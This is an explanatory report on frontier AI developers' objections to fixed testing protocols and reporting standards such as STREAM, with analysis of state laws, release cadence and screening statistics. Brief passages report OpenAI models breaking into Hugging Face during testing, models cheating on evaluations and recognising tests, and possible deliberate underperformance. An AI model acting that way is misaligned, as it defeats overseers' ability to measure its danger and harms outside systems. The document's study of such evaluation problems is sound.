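# Developer objections to fixed protocols and standard reports for frontier model testing

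## What a fixed test protocol and a standard report would require

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and several of them publish a report on the results. Each company largely decides for itself how to run the tests and what to report. Researchers and regulators have proposed two changes. The first is a fixed protocol, a written plan in which the developer states, before testing begins, which tests it will run, how and how often it will run them, and what each possible result would mean. The second is a reporting standard, a list of facts that every test report must include, whatever test the developer used.

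Developers have raised five main objections: models come out too quickly for fixed plans, testing methods go out of date, methods and models are confidential, published details could help attackers, and the work costs too much. Judging these objections depends on knowing what the proposals would require, which is less demanding and more varied than the phrase "standardised testing" suggests.

### How a developer tests a model

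Most of the tests in dispute are capability evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Developers also run red-teaming exercises, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and human uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a hard task with and without the model so that researchers can measure how much it helps.

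To test a model on a biology benchmark, the staff start from a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI and how. An example is a few people with undergraduate science degrees and little money who want to make a known pathogen. The staff choose questions about a skill that such people would lack, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. They also choose which version of the model to test, since a version with its safeguards switched on may refuse questions that it could answer well. They then use prompting, tools and fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples) to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Davidson and colleagues in which single elicitation techniques raised benchmark scores enough to rival much larger models.

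The model then answers the whole set, preferably several times, because its answers vary from run to run. The answers are checked against an answer key or marked by a panel of experts or a second AI model. The staff compare the score with a reference point, often human experts' score, and decide whether the model is capable enough to require stronger safeguards under the company's own safety policy.

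Test questions become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Its questions can also leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect memorised answers. The usual defence against leaks is a held-out test, whose questions are kept secret.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, issued a guide for outside testers. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), defines the protocol as the full set of procedures carried out during an evaluation: which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. Every tester has a protocol in this sense, but developers resist the proposal to write it down before testing begins.

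The public sees the model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes or files about a model's tests and risks. It usually appears with the release and can look like a scientific paper, although it often lacks details that a scientific reader would need. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published benchmark of laboratory questions, and turned its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but nobody can compare the score with earlier ProtocolQA scores without knowing exactly what OpenAI changed.

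### Four demands that the debate runs together

The first requirement is to fix the plan before testing, to stop people from moving the pass mark once they have seen the score. That is tempting when a launch date depends on the result. The developer can still change the plan through a dated amendment, which records the change and the reason for it and leaves the original visible. The International Network assumes that some testers will have to adjust prompts or scoring rules during testing, and asks them to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

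A second demand is that every developer use the same tests, so that readers can compare models from different companies. This demand would constrain a developer's methods the most, and there are good reasons to be wary of it. The International Network would always keep the scoring the same, but would let the prompts differ when the aim is to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, a paper with co-authors at Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Anthropic, argue that evaluations cannot be "one size fits all" and that measures have to improve with use. They cite car safety, where attention moved from driver error to seat belts and crashworthiness, and later to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. If regulators had fixed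 the first measure permanently, they would have kept counting driver errors. This is a persuasive argument against one permanent test for every model, but it gives a developer no reason to withhold which test it used.

The third demand is that the developer report a standard list of facts. The developer chooses the test and how to run it, then states details such as how many questions there were, which version of the model answered them, and who marked the answers.

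The last demand is that the company give an external assessor (a person or body outside the company) the means to test the model or review the company's own tests. People easily confuse this with reporting, because a report can describe outside checks, but a company can also give an assessor access and publish nothing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists what readers should know about an evaluation's context, including who the testers were, what access they had, and how the developer chose and paid them. It scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the testers' selection and pay. A report that states that no review took place, and justifies this, earns full marks for that item, so a company can report perfectly without giving any outsider access.

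When the demands are considered separately, each objection applies mainly to some of them. A company that releases a model every few weeks may struggle to write a careful plan each time, but it can still state afterwards how often it ran the test. The complaint that benchmarks go stale is an argument against making everyone use the same benchmark. Confidentiality matters most when outsiders want access to an unreleased model, and it affects only some of the facts on a reporting list. The danger of helping attackers applies to what a company publishes, and hardly at all to a plan it lodges privately with a government institute. The cost comes mainly from running extra tests and hosting assessors.

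Supporters also conflate the two demands. Model reports that give little detail are good evidence for a reporting standard, but much weaker evidence that every company should follow the same test protocol.

### What STREAM asks for

The most detailed reporting standard for these tests is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). Researchers at the evaluation organisation METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute GovAI and Stanford University wrote it with one independent researcher. They consulted 23 experts, some of them at frontier developers. The first version, from August 2025, covers benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and each criterion has a minimum level, a fuller level and an example of good reporting with invented figures.

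Three criteria concern threat relevance, the link between the test and an actual danger. One covers what score would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability. In the specimen, a score under 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates reach 60%. A higher score proves little, so more testing is needed.

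Nine criteria cover test construction, grading and scoring, and six of them apply only to tests with free-form answers. For example, if a second AI model grades the answers, the report should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. In the specimen, three microbiologists with doctorates regraded a random tenth of the answers (192 of 1,920), and their grades correlated with the model's at about 0.8.

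The first of the three criteria on elicitation covers which version of the model was tested and whether the public later received that version. The choice of version can affect scores in unexpected ways. McCaslin and colleagues note that in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that the extra training used to remove the safeguards may also have damaged the model's abilities.

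Model performance also has three criteria, which cover the scores. The report should give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs behind it. One example gives a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The report should also give results under other test conditions, if the developer tried any. In the example table, the same model's score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when it has better supporting software and more time and is scored on the best of five attempts. The examples do not all describe the same test, but if the 60% threshold from the earlier example applied here, the first score would clear the model and the second would not. A report that gave only the first score would be accurate but would omit the result above the threshold.

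Five criteria deal with baselines, the reference points used to interpret a score. Three apply if the developer tested humans, and the other two if it did not. A developer that tested humans should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. In the specimen, 15 experts averaged 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, and a sample that small makes "above expert level" a vague claim.

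The final five criteria cover the interpretation of results, and a developer can meet them once for a whole set of tests. One is a statement of how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and the example answer is two weeks. McCaslin and colleagues report that safety teams had a few hours or days before some past releases.

Many of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet them all. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20, including the five shared criteria on interpretation.

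Only two of STREAM's criteria touch on planning. The one about "ruling in" and "ruling out" requires the report, at its fuller level, to state whether the developer set the score ranges before or after it ran the test. The other, in the group on interpretation, requires the report to state what results would have falsified the developer's conclusion. At the fuller level, the report must also state whether the developer pre-registered this by recording it beforehand, either in public or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues plainly hope the answer will be yes, and they argue that pre-registration guards against shifting the goalposts. But the report only has to state whether it happened, and STREAM's reporting template offers "was not" as one of the two options. A company with no advance plan could meet the whole standard by saying so, and therefore even a sound objection to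 fixed protocols hardly applies to STREAM.

STREAM assesses only the reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a report on a badly flawed test can comply in full if it tells readers enough to spot the flaws. It counts only what appears in the model report itself, even if a missing fact is easy to find in another paper. It also does not require developers to publish information hazards, which are true facts whose publication could help someone do harm. For these, STREAM accepts an attestation, a statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld details and says what it concluded from them.

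Much of the design comes from medicine. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting the results of randomised clinical trials. It works as STREAM does, leaving researchers to choose their treatment and their question, and listing what a reader needs to know to judge the answer. A sister checklist, SPIRIT, lists what a trial's protocol should contain, and public registries record the plan before the results exist. Medicine thus has separate tools for demands that the AI debate tends to lump together. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT and the pre-registration movement in the social sciences as models, but grant that not every lesson will carry over. One difference is that a medical journal can send back a paper with an incomplete checklist, while a developer publishes its own model report without an outside editor.

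### What is voluntary and what is law

Neither STREAM nor the main American guidance on the subject, NIST AI 800-2, is binding. The American guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's own guide, published in July, still linked to that first draft.

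Three states have gone further and passed laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. As of December 2026, only California's is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and some duties in the Illinois law begin a year later.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks about tests |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary | Up to 28 facts about chemical and biological benchmarks |
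| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Good practice in choosing, running and reporting benchmarks |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results with each release |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, with a yearly independent audit |
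| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it is binding | Evaluations that are valid and reproducible |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heavier duties on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. The law's text appears in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the opening findings, the legislature declares that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but the operative clauses do not list the facts to report about each test. They require "summaries" of the developer's risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes these summaries satisfies the clause, and the law encourages developers to match industry best practice without requiring it.

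The same law requires something like a dated amendment. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule covers the company's general policy but not the plan for any particular test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

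New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment brought the act close to California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement of intent almost word for word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as a national standard in practice, since developers will offer the same models everywhere. Its *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives the staggered dates for Illinois.

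Illinois adds the fourth demand, a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out this audit as the step that California and New York did not take. California had considered annual third-party audits in an earlier, vetoed bill, but SB 53 left them out, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor judges whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following the company's own framework. That version does not require the auditor to rerun the capability tests.

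The International Network notes that the safety chapter of the EU code calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the United States, every jurisdiction that has legislated requires some reporting, and one state also requires some outside checking. None requires developers to fix a test plan in advance or to use the same tests as their rivals.

### Four tests for an objection

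A reader can put the same four questions to each of the developers' objections.

It is hard to weigh a developer's objection without knowing whether the harm it describes is real and how large it is. "This would slow us down" might mean a delay of an afternoon or of three months, and the developer is often the only party that could supply the figure.

Many objections are good arguments against requirements that nobody has proposed. A developer may be right that publishing its full set of biology questions would be reckless, but STREAM asks for only one sample question and lets the developer black out the dangerous parts.

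One test of an objection is whether a small change to the demand would resolve it. For most objections, some such change would keep most of the benefit, such as a dated amendment, a redaction with an attestation, or a delay in publication. If the change removes the harm, the objection is only an argument for making that change, and the developer should have no reason to oppose the amended demand.

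A developer that calls a fact too sensitive to publish, but publishes it when the figure is flattering, gives readers reason to doubt that it believes its own objection.

This last question is about why the developer raises the objection, while the first three are about whether it is correct. A self-serving objection may still be true. The warning against publishing dangerous biology questions suits developers very well, since it spares them scrutiny, but McCaslin and colleagues, who work outside the companies and want more disclosure, came to the same view and built redactions into their standard. Evaluators can also have an interest in the outcome. METR, where two of STREAM's authors work, evaluates frontier models itself and would presumably get more work from rules that call for more outside testing. If having an interest were enough to dismiss an argument, it would rule out most of the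 informed people on either side.

A developer's motive matters when the evidence for a claim is the developer's word. Anyone can count the weeks between two releases, but only the developer knows what a paragraph about prompting contains and how much a rival could learn from it. Such claims deserve less weight when the developer gains from being believed, and past cases suggest the reduction should be large. Volkswagen rigged the emissions tests of its own diesel cars, and McCaslin and colleagues cite this, along with the tobacco industry and the drug company Merck, as a reason to want strong reporting norms before anything similar happens in AI. An attestation helps because it comes from someone with less to gain than the developer.

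### A simple case: the number of questions

Under STREAM, a developer should state how many questions the test contained. If the developer used only part of the test, the fuller level of reporting also includes the size of the whole test and how the developer chose that part.

The number of questions limits what a score can prove. Suppose that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For example, say a model scores 50%, and the developer has announced that any score under 60% rules the danger out. With 500 questions, the interval runs from about 46% to 54%, entirely below the threshold. With 50 questions, it runs from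 about 36% to 64%, so the same score does not rule the danger out. Running the 50 questions ten times would not fix this, because repetition averages out only the model's own variability, and the developer would still know about only 50 questions. STREAM therefore also asks for the number of runs, under a separate criterion.

The objection to reporting the number of questions in a test is weak. The developer knows the number as soon as the test exists, so it can report it even on a tight schedule or budget, and whether the method is last year's or this year's. An attacker who learns that a biology test had 120 questions learns nothing about biology. A competitor might use the number to guess how much the company spent on the test, but it is hard to call that an important trade secret.

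The second question raises one real difficulty, because some tests have no questions to count. In these, the model works through a single long task in a simulated computer system. STREAM lets the developer give the number of subtasks or some other clear sign of the test's size instead. The third question matters when a test belongs to someone else, such as a government body that wants its details kept secret. A rounded figure would be enough for most readers, and an attestation would be enough for the rest. Answering the fourth would mean checking whether a company prints the number for some of its tests and omits it for others. A line-by-line comparison can show this kind of pattern, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) made one for three reports from that spring.

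Asking a developer to explain how it picked a subset of questions raises a more serious concern. If it picked them at random, saying so reveals nothing useful to an attacker. But it may have kept only the questions about the steps in making a weapon that its experts consider the true obstacles, and publishing that rule would tell an attacker where to concentrate. This harm is real, though probably modest, and STREAM's fuller level does include this explanation. The developer can avoid the harm by reporting only that it chose the questions for their relevance to the threat, giving the exact rule to a government institute, and publishing the institute's statement that the rule was sensible. The report can still include the number of questions.

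## The objection that models are released too quickly for a fixed plan

Release dates are public, so the complaint about speed is easier to check than most of what developers say about their testing. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Frontier developers now change their models every few weeks, often without a major new training run.
2. A full set of safety tests takes longer than a few weeks.
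3. A developer that fixes its plan in advance must therefore either hold back releases until the tests finish, or release on time and ignore the plan.

The developer concludes that it should decide for each model how much testing it has time for. Some companies do release models that quickly, and some tests are that slow. But this is a problem only if a fixed plan requires every test for every model, which it doesn't have to do.

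### How often models change

Google has recently released models at the fastest pace. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

| Gemini 4 model | First release in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | – |
| Carbon | 28 October | 28 |
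| Hydrogen | 12 November | 15 |
| Neon | 18 November | 6 |

Two of these dates need a qualification, because Argon and Carbon went only to selected users at first, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Hydrogen, which Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) presented as Google's model for everyday tasks, came out only six days before Neon. This gap does not show how long Google tested Neon, because a company works on several models at once and Neon may have been in testing for weeks by then.

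Models also go out of use quickly. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. If Google had begun six weeks of tests on the day Argon first appeared, the results would have arrived about a week before Neon replaced it.

Other intervals are longer. 字母榜's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a gap of 75 days between OpenAI's last two top models, about a month longer than a six-week test would take. Google was also slower in the summer. Fortune (2026) counted four of Google's smaller Flash models in 106 days, about one every five weeks, while the flagship that Google had promised for June was not released.

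Releases also differ in how much they improve on earlier models. Neon scored only one point more than Carbon on Artificial Analysis's general index, and its main advantages were speed and a lower cost per task. Carbon was a bigger step, gaining 126 points over Argon in the company's Elo ratings for office work. Neither figure measures a dangerous ability. Still, under a rule that treated Neon and Carbon alike, testers would probably spend a lot of effort on Neon and learn little new.

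OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A developer that trains a large model from scratch knows months ahead that a new model is coming and can book testers for the end of the run, while one that improves an existing model has less notice. But much of the improved model is unchanged, so earlier test results are still informative.

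### How long the tests take

Automated benchmarks are quick because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. In Artificial Analysis's tests of general ability, Carbon took about 36 minutes per task and Neon about 21. At 36 minutes each, 500 tasks would take 300 hours one after another. Fifty copies would finish them in six hours, and could run the whole set ten times in two and a half days. Elicitation takes extra time, but staff can reuse much of that work on the next model.

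Tests that involve people are slower. For a human uplift study, researchers have to recruit volunteers, supervise them and mark their work. If the study is in a laboratory, they also have to wait for cells to grow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists laboratory studies and independent assessments among its "resource-intensive" tests, but does not list how many days they take. A developer that raises this objection could support it by publishing how long each part of its last round of testing took.

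Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an idea of the work behind a full assessment. It runs to more than 90 pages and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, with separate sections on outside testing for each kind of misuse. Google's own summary, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), appeared 13 days after the first users received Argon and 15 days before Carbon. The work itself could have begun long before Google published the summary.

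The shortage of time has affected outside testers most. Some who spoke to the news site Axios in July 2026 were getting far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. They cannot run fifty copies at once, so a benchmark that takes the developer an afternoon may not fit in the time they have.

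Testers have an interest in asking for more access, and the article does not give a before-and-after figure for any particular model. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a plausible explanation for the short testing windows. He said companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, developers cause part of the shortage themselves and cannot cite it as proof that thorough testing does not fit the schedule.

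OpenAI may have shortened its internal reviews too. The Decoder's 2025 article on the company's updated framework mentioned reports of significant cuts to safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That could be true for whatever the automated tests measure well.

Newer models may need longer tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that short tests are bad at revealing problems that appear when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works on a long task or uses memory. The post suggests a minimum of 10 days of testing, possibly rising to 90. Ninety days is longer than any of the intervals above, so the objection is correct for the slowest tests, which do not fit release schedules.

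### OpenAI's two speeds of testing

In 2025, OpenAI itself made this point about the speed of releases. It responded by dividing its tests into quick ones for every covered model and slow ones for occasional use.

OpenAI's quick evaluations, called "scalable evaluations", are automated tests used as a proxy for a dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have that ability. Its slower "deep dives" check whether the automated tests are measuring the right thing. They may involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, scientists running a laboratory study, or an outside organisation doing its own assessment.

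Every model that the Preparedness Framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations before release. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders. If the scores are below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommend nothing further. It may also decide that the model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards, or ask for a deep dive because the evidence is unclear.

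An indicative threshold is already part of a fixed protocol, because OpenAI decides what a score will mean before it has the score. OpenAI designed the system for frequent releases, so it is hard to argue that speed prevents a developer from choosing thresholds in advance.

The rest of the system is looser. The framework calls for "periodic" deep dives but sets no timetable, and leaves the committee to decide when one is necessary. The final decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Some of this discretion is sensible, since a test can turn out to be faulty. But a company in a hurry can easily skip a deep dive if it happens only when somebody asks for it.

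The framework covers an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in ability. OpenAI can hardly know whether an update has done that until somebody tests it, so the rule works only if every update gets at least a quick test.

OpenAI came closer to this in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published on 28 May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Under the framework, OpenAI may run "light touch evaluations" when it releases an updated model or believes that a model's risks have changed. Every six months, it also decides whether to update its reports on the most capable models covered by the EU's AI Act. It can skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that released a better model every month could use that exemption almost indefinitely, although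 each new model would come with its own report.

The light-touch tests are the closest thing in OpenAI's policies to a rule for frequent releases, but they are optional. If OpenAI committed to running them on every update and said in advance which results would lead to a deep dive, it would have most of a fixed protocol with little extra testing.

### The trouble with release-day deadlines

A more careful critic can accept that developers should plan their tests and publish the results, and object only to making the report due on release day. Launches are already rushed, and if a report can delay one, the company will press its staff hard to finish on time, and quality will suffer. Safety researchers will also spend scarce hours rushing out a document that they could have written better, and with less effort, a few weeks later. This worry seems realistic, since McCaslin and colleagues found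 that some safety teams had only hours or days to consider results.

Testing a model on release day may also be too late, because a company's staff can use it for weeks or months before the public does. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could do damage inside the company's own systems. A model that the company never releases would not be tested at all. If pre-release duties became heavy enough, a company might keep its strongest models for internal use, and outsiders would know even less about them.

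An incident in July 2026 supports this part of the argument. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be one of the organisations with a permanent place inside the companies, but the order of events is not in dispute.

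Rapid releases are a good reason to set a different reporting deadline. A developer could report every quarter, or within a month of each release, and include any internal model that is much more capable than the ones on sale. Anthropic already does something similar. thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company publishes risk reports every three to six months, and still assesses each new model and issues a model card when it comes out. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on the scope and timing of these reports.

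With quarterly reporting, people may use a model for three months before anyone outside the company can read about its tests. In the meantime, the company relies on results from an earlier model. That is reasonable if abilities grow gradually and the safeguards are somewhat stronger than current models require, for instance because the company built them for the models it expects to have in six months. If progress speeds up, models will outgrow the safeguards sooner and the reports will have to come more often.

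A quarterly report also needs a plan written in advance, perhaps more than a release-day report does. After three months of frequent releases, a company has results from many tests on many model versions. Without a plan, it could choose the results that look best and present them as its assessment for the quarter.

The minimum testing period that annawang proposes is another way to deal with the rush. The developer would give an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. Finishing early would not bring the launch forward, so staff would have little reason to hurry. The period would delay the company's internal work as well as its products. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a 30-day review, which is longer than any of the gaps between the four Gemini 4 releases.

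### Could developers slow down?

One answer to the whole objection is that nobody forces a company to release a model every two weeks. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google was aiming to release its Flash models "almost at a monthly cadence". The monthly pace was therefore a business target, and a company that chooses its own pace has a weak case for saying that pace prevents it from planning its tests.

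Companies also let dates slip when they want to. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026. In July the company promised it "as soon as it's ready", and by early September it had still not appeared. Argon, released at the end of that month, was Google's first new model above the Flash class in more than seven months.

OpenAI has slowed down for the sake of safety. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models it intended to release. The company had also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. OpenAI added that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and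 delays to frontier research".

Developers reply that one company cannot slow down alone, because its customers would move to a rival and the most advanced models would come from whichever company cared least about testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on competitors. Researchers outside the companies take the competitive pressure seriously too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

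The effect of a short delay is less clear. Three months after OpenAI announced its pause, Artificial Analysis still ranked the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ahead of all four Gemini 4 models. This suggests that a company can lose two weeks and stay near the front. But it is only one case, and OpenAI had paused only part of its work, so it is weak evidence about a delay of several months.

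The reply is also a better argument for a common rule than for no rule. If every developer had to follow the same test schedule, none would lose ground to the others by doing so. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier AI companies called in September for "pacing the frontier". A shared schedule should appeal to anyone who wants the industry to slow down but thinks no company can do it alone.

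A schedule must still be one that people will follow. GovAI's researchers think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not honour. A company would probably not follow a plan that demanded six weeks of tests before every fortnightly release.

### One plan for a family of models

A realistic plan can cover all the models that a developer builds from the same base. Its protocol lists the tests in a full round, the shorter set of tests for each release, and the results that would lead to an extra full round. The developer writes the protocol once and makes any changes through dated amendments, so planning adds very little to the work on each release.

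The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a company releases a model every two weeks, or 26 a year, and its full battery of tests takes six weeks. The table compares running the full battery on every release with running it four times a year and giving every release a two-day screen.

| | Full battery for every release | Four full rounds and a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Full testing per year | 26 × 6 = 156 weeks | 4 × 6 = 24 weeks |
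| Screening per year | None | 26 × 2 = 52 days |
| Test teams needed | 3 | 1 |
| Usual wait before a release | 6 weeks | 2 days |

Even under the heavier plan, the company could release just as many models, because three teams working in parallel could finish a battery every two weeks. But every model would come out six weeks later, and testing would cost far more. Under the lighter plan, the 52 days of screening would take a little over ten working weeks. Adding the full rounds brings the total to about 34 weeks, so one team could do all the work in a year and have time for two extra full rounds.

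The saving depends on the rule for calling an extra round. A workable rule would require one if any of these things happened:

- The new model scored more than five points above the last fully tested model on any screening test, or reached the danger threshold for that test.
- The developer made a change that the screen could not measure, such as using a new base model, adding powerful tools or letting customers fine-tune the model.
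- The screen gave no usable answer, because the model refused the questions, seemed to underperform on purpose or scored close to the maximum.

Each release has to be compared with the last fully tested model, because many small gains can add up. Suppose that a gain of more than five points triggers a full round of testing, the last fully tested model scored 45%, and each release adds two points. Comparing each release only with the one before it would never trigger a full round. Compared with the original 45%, the third release scores 51% and triggers one. Similarly, under the rule annawang proposes, a model family comes under the waiting period once any version is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait.

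The plan should also state what happens to a release that triggers the rule. If the model has reached a danger threshold, the company should hold it back until the full round of tests is over. If it has only improved faster than expected, a limited release to selected users might be acceptable while testing continues. Google's staggered releases of Argon and Carbon suggest this would be practical.

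The screen must also be large enough to avoid frequent false alarms. For a score near 50% on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points. A model no better than the old one would exceed the five-point margin by chance about 16% of the time. At 26 releases a year, that would cause about four unnecessary full rounds annually, more than the team has time for. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.2 points, and a false alarm would happen about once in three years. Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise further, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. At Carbon's 36 minutes per task, fifty copies of a model could complete 1,000 tasks in 12 hours, well within the two days.

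The screen can also miss real improvements. A model whose true score was exactly five points higher would trigger a full round only about half the time, so the developer should set the margin well below the smallest gain that would worry it.

The lighter plan also has weaknesses that adding questions would not fix. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies, and a model could become much better at helping a novice in a real laboratory without doing much better on written questions. Chan told Axios that models have begun to cheat on evaluations and to recognize when they are being tested, which makes a familiar automated test especially easy to cheat on. If the automated tests gave misleading results for a model released just after a full round had begun, the company would start the next full round 13 weeks later and have the results six weeks after that. By then, the model would have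 been in use for 19 weeks and the company would have released nine more.

Models already on sale can also become more dangerous when users find better prompts and tools, so OpenAI treats any single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower limit on what it can do. Each full round should therefore include retests of older models that customers still use. To cover models that never reach the public, the plan would have to count first use inside the company as a release, which would mean more than 26 screens a year.

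## The objection that testing methods go out of date

In July 2025, Anthropic called for rules requiring the largest frontier developers to publish their safety policies and a summary of their tests, and warned governments against going much further. It argued in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that rigid official standards would be counterproductive because "evaluation methods become outdated within months".

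The argument assumes that tests lose their value in months while laws take years to change. If so, a law that names a particular test will soon require developers to run one that measures nothing useful. Testers would waste time on it, and the public might take a pass as proof that the model was safe.

Anthropic resisted official test methods but asked for official reporting duties. In the same document, it called for a "minimum set of standards". Under its proposal, a developer would publish a system card with each release, summarising its test procedures and results, and would update the card after any substantial revision of the model. A developer that lied about following its own safety policy would break the law.

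### What the Frontier Model Forum asked for

The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit that frontier developers support, made a milder version of the argument in a September 2024 letter to NIST responding to draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. The Forum called the science of AI safety "still relatively immature" and asked that best practices change as knowledge improves.

NIST's draft recommended that developers describe each test in enough detail for somebody else to reproduce it. The Forum agreed that this openness was crucial, but wanted the guidance to warn that publication could help attackers and let test questions leak into training data. It suggested disclosing only some of the prompts. It also asked for more detail on which outside experts to consult, on the difference between a bare model and a product with safeguards, and on marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds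 to what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. The Forum was not asking, in these requests, for freedom from a written plan.

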